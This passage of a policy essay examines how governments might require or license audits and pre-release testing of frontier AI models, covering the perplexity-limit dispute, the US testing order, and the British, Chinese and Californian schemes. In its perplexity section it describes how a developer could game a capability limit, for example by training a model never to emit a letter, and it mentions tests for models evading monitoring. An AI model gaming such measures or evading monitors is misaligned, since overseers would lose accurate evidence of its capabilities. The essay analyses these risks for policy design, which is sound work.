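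Companies did not all agree. NTIA cited Anthropic among those who recommended mandatory red-teaming for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. OpenAI thought voluntary commitments should be enough, at least for pre-deployment testing, though in 2026 it supported the Illinois law. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, wanted developers of foundation models to undergo third-party audits before and after release.

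NTIA supported requiring independent evaluation "where warranted". It thought such requirements would act as a check on false claims and risky AI, and would also give people a reason to develop better evaluation methods. The second point reverses the standards-first order, because NTIA expects the requirements to lead to better measurement. The agency acknowledged that standards were scarce and that requirements would burden small businesses, but replied that governments could manage the costs. It listed suggestions from commenters, including a board that would save each sector the expense of writing its own audit standards, and rules that let auditors run specific queries on a company's data without copying it.

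The reply is stronger on cost than on measurement. A standards board could stop several agencies from paying for the same work, but somebody would still have to work out how to test a model for dangerous abilities. NTIA's phrase "where warranted" would allow a compromise in which governments require evaluations first where usable measures exist.

### The argument over perplexity

In November and December 2026 the leading laboratories gave a public demonstration of how hard it is to agree on what to measure. The dispute concerned perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Testers give the model passages that were not in its training data. For each word, they record the probability p that the model assigned to the word that actually came next:

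perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

If the model gave every correct word a probability of one in four, its perplexity would be 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely words each time. A lower score is better. Researchers often report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. (In practice, models predict tokens, which are often fragments of words.)

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and he published the company's own figures, which laboratories rarely do.

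On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. They also did not define what counts as adequate proof.

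Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but doubted that loss alone could support a limit. Developers measure loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to teach the model to solve problems and write code. Loss does not measure what the model gains in that second stage.

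Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures that Kaplan used. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of what finished models can do:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
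| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with nearly identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises Anthropic's worry that laboratories would respond to a limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, which brings its own problems in keeping models under control.

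Comparing laboratories is difficult too. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) notes that each laboratory measures loss on its own data, and that models split text into tokens differently, which changes the score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could fix much of this fairly easily with a shared set of test passages. They worry more about cheating. A developer could train a capable model never to produce the letter Z, which would make its perplexity infinite on any text containing that letter, because the model would give the text zero probability. Somebody would notice that trick, but anyone who had not read the training code and data might miss subtler ones.

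Perplexity is more exact than almost any other AI measure, but experts still dispute whether it measures what a limit should restrict. Supporters of building standards first can fairly cite this as evidence. A legislature that had written a perplexity limit into law in November would have faced this dispute in December.

Yet none of the main participants proposed waiting for a settled science. Pachocki himself had acknowledged that perplexity misses progress made after pretraining. Faisal reports that Kaplan wants to track loss alongside a score for finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research, and wants outside auditors working inside laboratories to verify the numbers. Larsen and colleagues would accept the flawed limit now, if a reasonable third party judged compliance, and improve it later. They differ from Kaplan mainly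 over whether an incomplete measure is good enough to start with. The answer depends on how dangerous one thinks the next few months will be, so better statistics alone will not settle it.

### How long "first" would last

Standards-first proposals often have no end date, so companies can easily use them to avoid audits indefinitely. TechNet called mandatory audits premature in its comments to NTIA, and in 2026 it was still objecting to the Illinois audits because there were no national standards. It may have been right both times. But a company that dislikes audits can always find another gap in the science, because models keep changing and researchers never finish refining their tests. NetChoice asked Illinois to delay until the foundations were in place but proposed no deadline. Even a firm timetable can slip, as it did when the technical standards for the EU's AI Act ran late.

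The best answer is to fund the work and set deadlines for it. A legislature might give CAISI, if its budget allowed, eighteen months to publish a method for testing whether models help with biological weapons. After a year, two teams working separately would test the same model and publish how far their results differed. If CAISI missed the final deadline, audits would begin anyway under a simpler interim method. This fallback matters most because companies would gain much less from delay and would have a reason to help finish the standard.

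Neither Britain nor Illinois has done all of this. Britain has money and a list of first-year tasks, but it has set no date for certification and no consequence for missing one. Illinois has set a firm date for audits but has no process for writing the standards auditors would use to judge whether a framework is adequate.

Deadlines would work better for some parts of the science than for others. A government can schedule a trial to see whether two teams get the same result, but evidence on whether a test predicts harm has to wait until people use the models. Officials under pressure to meet a deadline might also publish a poor method, setting the bad precedent the policy was meant to prevent. They could reduce that risk by giving the first version an expiry date.

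## The case for government testing before release

If an auditor discovers a year after a model's release that it can help someone build a biological weapon, the discovery may come too late. Supporters of government testing therefore think a rough check before release is worth more than a thorough one afterwards.

How much a company can undo depends on how it released the model. If Larkfield runs its large model on its own servers, it can switch the model off, but it can't take back a laboratory protocol that a user has copied or undo a break-in at a hospital's network. If Larkfield publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained program), anyone can keep a copy, remove the safeguards and run it indefinitely. The case for testing before release is therefore strongest for models with downloadable weights.

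Early access can also give defenders a head start. A model that finds flaws in software is useful both to people who fix them and to people who exploit them. If banks and utilities get it a few weeks before everyone else, they can repair some of their systems first. This benefit doesn't depend on the tests being very accurate.

Governments also have relevant knowledge that private auditors lack. To judge whether a model could help someone attack a power grid or build a nuclear device, testers need to know which steps are hard, and much of that knowledge is secret. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have the defence, intelligence and health agencies work with the national laboratories to set hazard levels for AI. Each level would require its own safeguards, as nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels already do.

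### The comparison with medicines and aircraft

American drug makers cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, and airlines cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration certifies the design. Supporters argue that a model that might help someone kill thousands of people should have to pass a similar check before a company can release it.

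The comparison with drugs and aircraft supports making companies wait, but it is weaker support for having officials run the tests. Drug regulators mostly review trials that the manufacturer ran or paid for. Aviation regulators leave much of the detailed work to manufacturers' own employees, an arrangement that failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Both regulators also judge a fairly well-defined product. A drug maker seeks approval for a particular illness and dose, and an aircraft maker has to meet published airworthiness rules. A general-purpose model has no single use, and American officials have published no pass mark for it.

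### How Washington came to test models

The US government was testing models under agreements with their developers well before it had a policy of reviewing them. Anthropic and OpenAI reached the first agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, and CAISI later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026.

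CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can find out what a model can do as well as what it usually refuses to do. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. NIST describes any resulting improvements to products as voluntary.

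Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the May agreements a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails. The main cause seems to have been Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic presented in April. The model could find complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them, and Anthropic said the model had already found thousands, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the White House then met with technology companies and trade groups about such models, and discussed having the Pentagon lead safety tests of AI that governments use.

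Officials were also trying to control who could use Mythos. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that Anthropic had shared it with 50 organizations and wanted to add 70 more, but the White House opposed this. Officials cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government.

### What the June 2026 order provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with model testing in a single section.

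**Identifying the models.** The order gave officials 60 days to build a classified benchmarking process to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not publicly define that term and, unlike the Illinois law, sets no threshold for computing power or revenue. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects sensitive government networks, makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. That phrase could mean setting the threshold or deciding whether a given model crosses it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) treats it as covering both.

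The same officials had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer can also help the government choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, who may get the model well before the public does, though many news reports describe the period as 30 days before public release. If Larkfield plans to give its model to 20 banks on June 1 and to everyone on July 1, officials could have it from May 2, 60 days before the public launch. The order doesn't limit how long the partner stage lasts. A draft from May would have allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial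 Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Larkfield would have no right to see the questions, the threshold, its score or the reasons for a decision. The order creates no legal rights against the government, so Larkfield could not sue to enforce it.

Developers don't have to take part in any of this, and the order states that nothing in its testing section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. The law firm Ropes & Gray still calls the order voluntary only "in form" in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), because it sets up a substantial system for reviewing models.

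### What is known about how it works

The government's strongest interventions came before the framework was ready. In June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic took both offline within days of unveiling them. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that two weeks later the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5 again. On the same day, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to about 20 customers the administration had approved. OpenAI complied but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

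A White House official told CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". In CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), however, an anonymous source said the government would have to explicitly approve each partner for early access.

Officials finished the framework by their August 1 deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. Only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records. The government released 132 pages but blacked out nearly everything of substance, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*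 (Marcus, 2026). The White House later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement it made in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

CAISI has also become less open. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that officials had told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the order. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that it had still not resumed publishing in November. By then the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It had a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent director.

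Outsiders have little evidence to judge the American system by. They can't tell which models the NSA has designated, or whether its tests have led any developer to change or delay a model.

### Britain's tests by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023, also depends on developers' consent. Leading laboratories have let it test models before release, but no law requires them to. The institute's annual budget is about eight times CAISI's, according to figures from ABC News.

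That money has not secured access. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until US officials had tested them. A senior American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners got the models. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute.

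Parliament could require a British test before any model goes on sale in Britain. That would strengthen the institute's position, but developers could launch in Britain later. The institute would then be testing models that people elsewhere were already using.

### China's compulsory assessment

China has gone further than either country. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details with the authorities. Regulators have required this filing before launch, and hundreds of services have completed it.

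A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, specifies how to do the assessment. It is formally a recommendation, but providers rely on it when preparing their filings. It sets minimum sizes for three banks of test questions, and a pass mark for each:

| Type of question | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Might draw out unsafe content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
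| Model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

These marks measure how a service answers questions about content Chinese authorities consider unsafe. The standard lists 31 risks, including discrimination and infringement of other people's rights, but the first group concerns violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state. The third bank contains questions on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a provider cannot pass by making its model refuse anything sensitive.

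The marks are weak evidence of what a model could do without its safeguards. A model capable of explaining how to make a nerve agent could pass if it usually refused to do so. The pass marks are also lenient for dangerous subjects. A service can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, or after answering 15 of 300 questions that it should have refused. That error rate may be tolerable for offensive remarks, but one correct answer about making a nerve agent could be too many.

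Providers can run the assessment themselves or hire someone else to do it, so even in China much of the testing evidence comes from the company, as it does with medicines. The Chinese system shows that a government can run a compulsory check across a large industry and publish the scores needed to pass. It also shows that officials with this power may use it to control political speech.

| | United States | Britain | China |
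|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | No | No | Yes, for many public services |
| Who tests? | NSA and CAISI | AISI | The provider or a contractor; officials review the filing |
| Main concern | Cyberattacks and other security risks | Severe security risks | Prohibited content |
| Can the testing body block a release? | No | No | Yes, by withholding the filing |

### Secret rules

Secrecy is the most common complaint about the American framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the government to publish the framework. Stan also notes that officials largely left open-source model developers out of the preview, so large companies had a better idea of what was coming. This omission is odd because checks before release matter most for open models. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer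 told Marcus that rules known only to a few powerful people are "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse".

Supporters have good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train their models to do well on published questions, and detailed questions about cyberattacks might help attackers. But this doesn't justify keeping the procedure secret. Officials could publish how a developer disputes a result, how long each stage lasts and who qualifies as a trusted partner without revealing the questions. The order classifies the benchmarking process but does not require officials to keep the rest of the framework secret.

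The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and applies it, with nobody outside the agency to catch its mistakes. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, carry out the assessments, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. But they depend on the Defense Department, so they would probably be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

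### A narrow test

The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. If Larkfield's model could guide a beginner through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking, it would not count as a covered frontier model. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* says that, judging from leaks, the framework does not seem to address many of the core concerns about AI safety.

CAISI's agreements cover national security risks more broadly. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes a hazard scale that would be broader still, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. Supporters can also reply that it makes sense for a government to begin where its own experts know most. This is a fair defence of a first step, as long as nobody treats a pass on the cyber benchmark as evidence that a model is safe in other ways. Even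 for the risks they cover, tests before release can miss how a model will behave in use.

### Too little power, or too much

Under the order, the NSA could conclude that a model was extremely dangerous and the developer could still release it the next day. This is a serious weakness if the purpose is to prevent irreversible harm, because a reckless developer is the least likely to volunteer.

Yet the events of June suggest that the government can stop a release when it wants to. The Commerce Department's directive made Anthropic withdraw two models, and OpenAI restricted a third after a request. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained to O'Brien of a system with "No law. No process. No oversight." The government could use this power without publishing test results to justify it. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of Fable 5 and found no risks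 beyond those posed by other public models.

This worries people who think politicians might use the gate to reward friends and punish critics. Anthropic was suing the government at the time, after the Pentagon labelled it a national security risk because it raised ethical concerns about the use of AI in war. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. An official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told ABC News that the White House might soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

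Nobody has publicly shown that officials altered a test result for political reasons, but outsiders would have little chance of finding out while the results stay secret.

Congress could remedy both complaints by giving a testing body the power to delay a release, but only on published grounds, for a fixed period and with a right of appeal to a court. Companies would know when and for how long a release could be delayed, and officials would find it harder to act on a grudge. Drug and aircraft makers already have similar protections. The Trump administration has ruled out a licensing requirement under its order, so such a system would need a change of policy as well as a new law.

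### Delay

David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on technology, fears that American developers will fall behind if they have to wait. He was reacting to Kimi K3, a Chinese model that had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6 in July 2026. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote in a post that CNBC quoted. An American test would not stop a foreign developer from publishing a model with the same abilities.

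That limits what testing can achieve, but a short review can still be useful. If a similar foreign model is likely to appear within weeks, American hospitals and utilities have more reason to use those weeks to fix their software. The argument is much stronger against a long or open-ended review. The burden on developers depends partly on whether they can plan for a review, and the law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), advises them to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules. They could not have planned for the Commerce Department's June directive, which took effect after Anthropic had launched its models.

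## The case for licensing auditors and phasing duties in

Illinois legislators required audits before anyone had decided who was qualified to do them. Supporters of licensing want the government to decide first who may audit frontier developers and by what methods, then make audits compulsory once some auditors have qualified. The first licensed auditors would work with imperfect methods, and officials would raise the requirements as everyone involved learned more.

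The auditors would be private independent verification organizations. Fathom, a nonprofit funded by philanthropy that takes no donations from AI companies, developed the idea and has promoted it to policymakers across the country. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes it as a middle ground between companies assessing themselves and direct government review. The office of Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the main federal proposals, argues that private bodies are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". They may be more agile at auditing, but a regulator still needs its own experts to judge whether an auditor's methods are sound.

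The best argument for phasing is that nobody can design the finished system in advance. *SB 813* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a 2024 statement in which Anthropic made this case. The company expected the law to require third-party testing eventually, but thought the right standards had to be found by prototyping a system and collecting evidence. By June 2026 Anthropic no longer favored gradual steps. It wanted developers to engage a qualified evaluator within six months of a law's enactment, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted government to block models that did not meet high safety standards.

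### How a licensed auditor would work

The most detailed version of the model is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license and supervise IVOs.

An applicant would submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, its staff's qualifications, how it would get developers to fix problems, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate to ensure that the models it assessed reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

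The bill defines "acceptable" by weighing a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose Larkfield's large model brings benefits worth $2 billion a year, and an IVO estimates a 1% yearly chance of a $20 billion disaster. The expected loss is $200 million a year, so on a simple comparison the model passes. If another IVO puts the chance at 15%, the expected loss is $3 billion and the model fails. The bill doesn't prescribe this arithmetic, but any method has to deal with the same uncertain probability. Licensing therefore moves the measurement problem from the auditor to the official who approves the auditor's plan. That official might be strict and license nobody, or lax and approve any plan that looked thorough.

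Once hired, the IVO would have more access than Illinois guarantees. It could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The developer could impose only narrow security rules, and the IVO would have to report any material limit on what it could see.

At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. If Larkfield received a report on March 1 finding that its biological threshold would trip too late, it would have until March 15 to tell the IVO what it planned to do. The IVO would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the plan was good enough. By March 31, Larkfield would have to send that opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the original report. The bill leaves the deadline for making the changes to later regulations.

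An IVO would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, if it lost its independence, or if it departed from its plan in a way that seriously impaired its work. It would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to carry unacceptable risk, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. That exception gives auditors a strong reason to report problems, but it may also encourage them to pad their reports with minor worries in case one turns out to matter.

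The UK government feared that certifying auditors' methods would stop those methods from developing. The obsolescence rule partly addresses this concern, because an IVO that did not update its methods would eventually have to stop work.

An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination, and then for renewable periods of 90 days on written findings. The developer could ask for a hearing and challenge a final order in court. This process would be the only way federal officials could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. It would supply much of the procedure missing when the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's models in June, though officials who gave a different reason could still act outside it.

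### Which duty starts when

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A "large" frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois, but the auditor would not need a licence. The first audit would be due a year after enactment. Six months before that, the Under Secretary would have to publish minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company could no longer pass by promising very little. Very large developers would need the same audit and also a licensed IVO to judge whether their framework and safeguards were adequate. The IVO requirement would begin a year after the Under Secretary first licensed an IVO with the capacity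 to take on a client.

If Larkfield had earned $2 billion and spent $3 billion on AI development over three years, it would count as large. An auditor would find that it skipped the biological test in March, but no IVO would have to judge whether its danger threshold was sensible.

The IVO start date corrects a flaw in the U.S. House of Representatives' earlier *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft gave every large developer a year from enactment to hire a licensed IVO to assess both compliance and adequacy, even if nobody had a licence by then. NetChoice's complaint about "non-existent auditors" would have fully applied to that draft.

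The correction creates a different weakness, because adequacy reviews would never begin if the Under Secretary never licensed anyone, and the bill sets no final deadline. Congress would at least know about the delay, since its investigative agency, the Government Accountability Office, would report every year on how many IVOs existed and what was holding the market back. Compliance audits, which are easier, would still start on a fixed date. It is sensible to hold the harder adequacy reviews until somebody can do them, as long as that eventually happens.

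Funding could determine how long it lasts. The June draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, which would have done the licensing. The FRONTIER Act authorises no comparable sum for the Under Secretary.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Must developers take part? | Who sets the yardstick? | Start date | Protection from lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (law) | No | Auditors propose methods; a state agency sets criteria for the auditors | Agency's criteria due by January 1, 2028 | None automatic; a court may take an audit into account |
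| Virginia SB 384 (law) | No, it orders a study | Undecided | None | None |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Yes, if large | Auditors propose methods; CAISI approves them | One year after enactment | Auditors immune |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (bill) | Yes, if large | The developer's framework, above a federal minimum | One year after enactment | None |
| FRONTIER Act, adequacy review (bill) | Yes, if very large | Auditors propose methods; the Under Secretary approves them | One year after an IVO is licensed and available | Auditors immune except for willful misconduct |
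| California ASSURE Act (bill) | Yes, if spending over $100 million a year on frontier research | State law, applied by evaluators the state assigns | Sponsor's summary gives none | Sponsor's summary mentions none |

Nobody has yet made a developer hire a licensed auditor. Obernolte and Trahan never formally introduced the Great American AI Act, which was still a draft in December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since. Unless the bill passes before a new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. But OpenAI endorsed the bill's audit requirement in September, the first time the company had backed a federal mandate of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure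 that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026).

Virginia's legislators scaled back their plans the most. Early versions of SB 384 would have set up a licensing system, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but the version they enacted in 2026 only requires the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study one.

### How California's bill lost its standards

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 changed so much on its way to becoming law that people who supported or opposed it at different times were arguing about different policies.

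In 2025, California's SB 813 would have let private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" certify AI systems. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, a certificate might have protected the developer if someone later sued over harm. By January 2026 the certifiers had become independent verification organizations (IVOs), and the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) describes a new state commission on AI standards and safety to oversee them.

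The June version was the most ambitious about standards. It gave the commission seven members, including people from AI businesses, a safety researcher, a workers' representative and the head of the state accountancy board. The commission would have written minimum standards for checking whether a system met California law and advanced standards for checking whether it went well beyond the law. Ordinary auditors could have used the minimum standards, while IVOs, which the Assembly committee called "effectively super-auditors", would have had to show that they could apply the advanced ones. Several technology trade associations opposed the bill.

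Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much more limited law on September 9, 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates no commission and does not require the state to write either set of standards. The Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating IVOs, and applicants will propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider an applicant's expertise and independence, and must write procedures for suspending an IVO over misrepresentation, conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. It must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify existing standards.

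A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) calls the two laws "new audit requirements", which is misleading because SB 813 expressly allows developers to operate in California without hiring an IVO.

The June version would have set a public standard for AI systems before auditors applied it, which is the order that standards-first supporters want. The final law starts with the auditors and leaves the standard largely to them. This is quicker and lets several methods compete. But two IVOs could reach different verdicts on the same model and both remain in good standing, and a developer could choose the IVO with the more lenient method.

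California has also taken only the first half of the phased approach, designating auditors without requiring audits. A designation is worth little to an audit firm if no client needs one, so the law does less to ease the shortage of auditors than a mandate would. Miranda Bogen told CIO Dive that the two laws were "the first step" towards a system with more required or expected audits. Illinois may create some demand for designations, because a Californian designation would help an auditor show the "demonstrated competence" that Illinois asks for. The timing is awkward, however, because California's criteria are due on the day the Illinois audit duty begins.

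### Evaluators inside the companies

On December 7, 2026, three months after Newsom signed SB 813, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the ASSURE Act, which would go much further. It would have the state assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers, according to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. The state's Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release.

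The FRONTIER Act would let a developer choose its own licensed IVO, whereas under the ASSURE Act the state would choose the evaluator, who would then have less reason to please the company. An evaluator who works at the company every day might also notice a skipped test within a week, while a yearly auditor would read about it months later. But evaluators who work alongside a company's staff may come to share their outlook, so the state would probably need to rotate them.

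The bill also defines a large developer by its research spending alone. This definition could cover a company such as Safe Superintelligence, which might fall below any revenue threshold.

It is less clear where the evaluators would come from. The state agency has barely begun work on its criteria for IVOs, and the ASSURE Act would need people with the same rare skills. If legislators passed the act quickly, California would adopt a compulsory scheme before learning anything from its voluntary one.

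### A licence as a shield

Some critics of licensing fear that official certification would protect companies more than the public. The 2025 version of SB 813 gave them good reason for that fear. Someone harmed by a certified model would have had to overcome the certificate in court, even if the certifier had missed an obvious danger, and developers would have had a strong incentive to look for a lenient certifier.

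The final law drops that protection. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, a proper audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer can still tell a jury that it hired a respected auditor, but the injured person can reply that the audit was poor or that the company ignored it. The FRONTIER Act also gives developers no immunity.

The bill does give auditors immunity. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. A bank that lost $1 billion because an IVO was careless could recover nothing from it. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from the federal law that shields makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Victims would need clear and convincing evidence, and could not obtain the IVO's internal documents until it had had a chance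 to ask the court to dismiss the case. An IVO that had followed the rules could not be held liable, as a matter of law. The June draft also made IVOs immune, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

There is a reasonable case for some protection from liability. The bill covers disasters on the same scale as the Illinois Act does, and a research nonprofit with a few dozen staff could not survive a claim over one. Without a limit on liability, the most careful groups might refuse the work and leave it to firms with less to lose. Even with a limit, an IVO would still risk losing its licence.

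Losing a licence is a weak substitute for a lawsuit, though. The bill sets no fine for an IVO, even one that knowingly misleads the government in a report. If only two or three IVOs existed, officials might hesitate to close one, because its clients would have nowhere else to go. Oddly, the immunity from negligence suits covers IVOs, whose job is harder and more consequential, but not the unlicensed firms that would do compliance audits. Congress could protect IVOs from ruin and still punish carelessness by capping the damages they owe for negligence or requiring them to carry insurance up to a fixed sum.

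### Suspending state laws

The federal proposals would also preempt some state AI laws, meaning states could no longer enforce them. Preemption has a poor record in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

The Great American AI Act draft was narrower. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but states could still have regulated how people use them. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that many state laws do not neatly separate development from use. For example, a chatbot law might require a company to change how it trains a model.

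The FRONTIER Act replaces that broad test with three subjects on which states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets, so the sponsors evidently think the ban covers existing laws despite the word "new". Unlike the draft's ban, this one has no expiry date.

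It would also begin too early. If the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, states would have to stop enforcing their own rules that day, so the Illinois audits would never start. But large developers would not need a federal safety framework or a compliance audit until March 1, 2028. For that year, no law would require them to publish and follow a framework.

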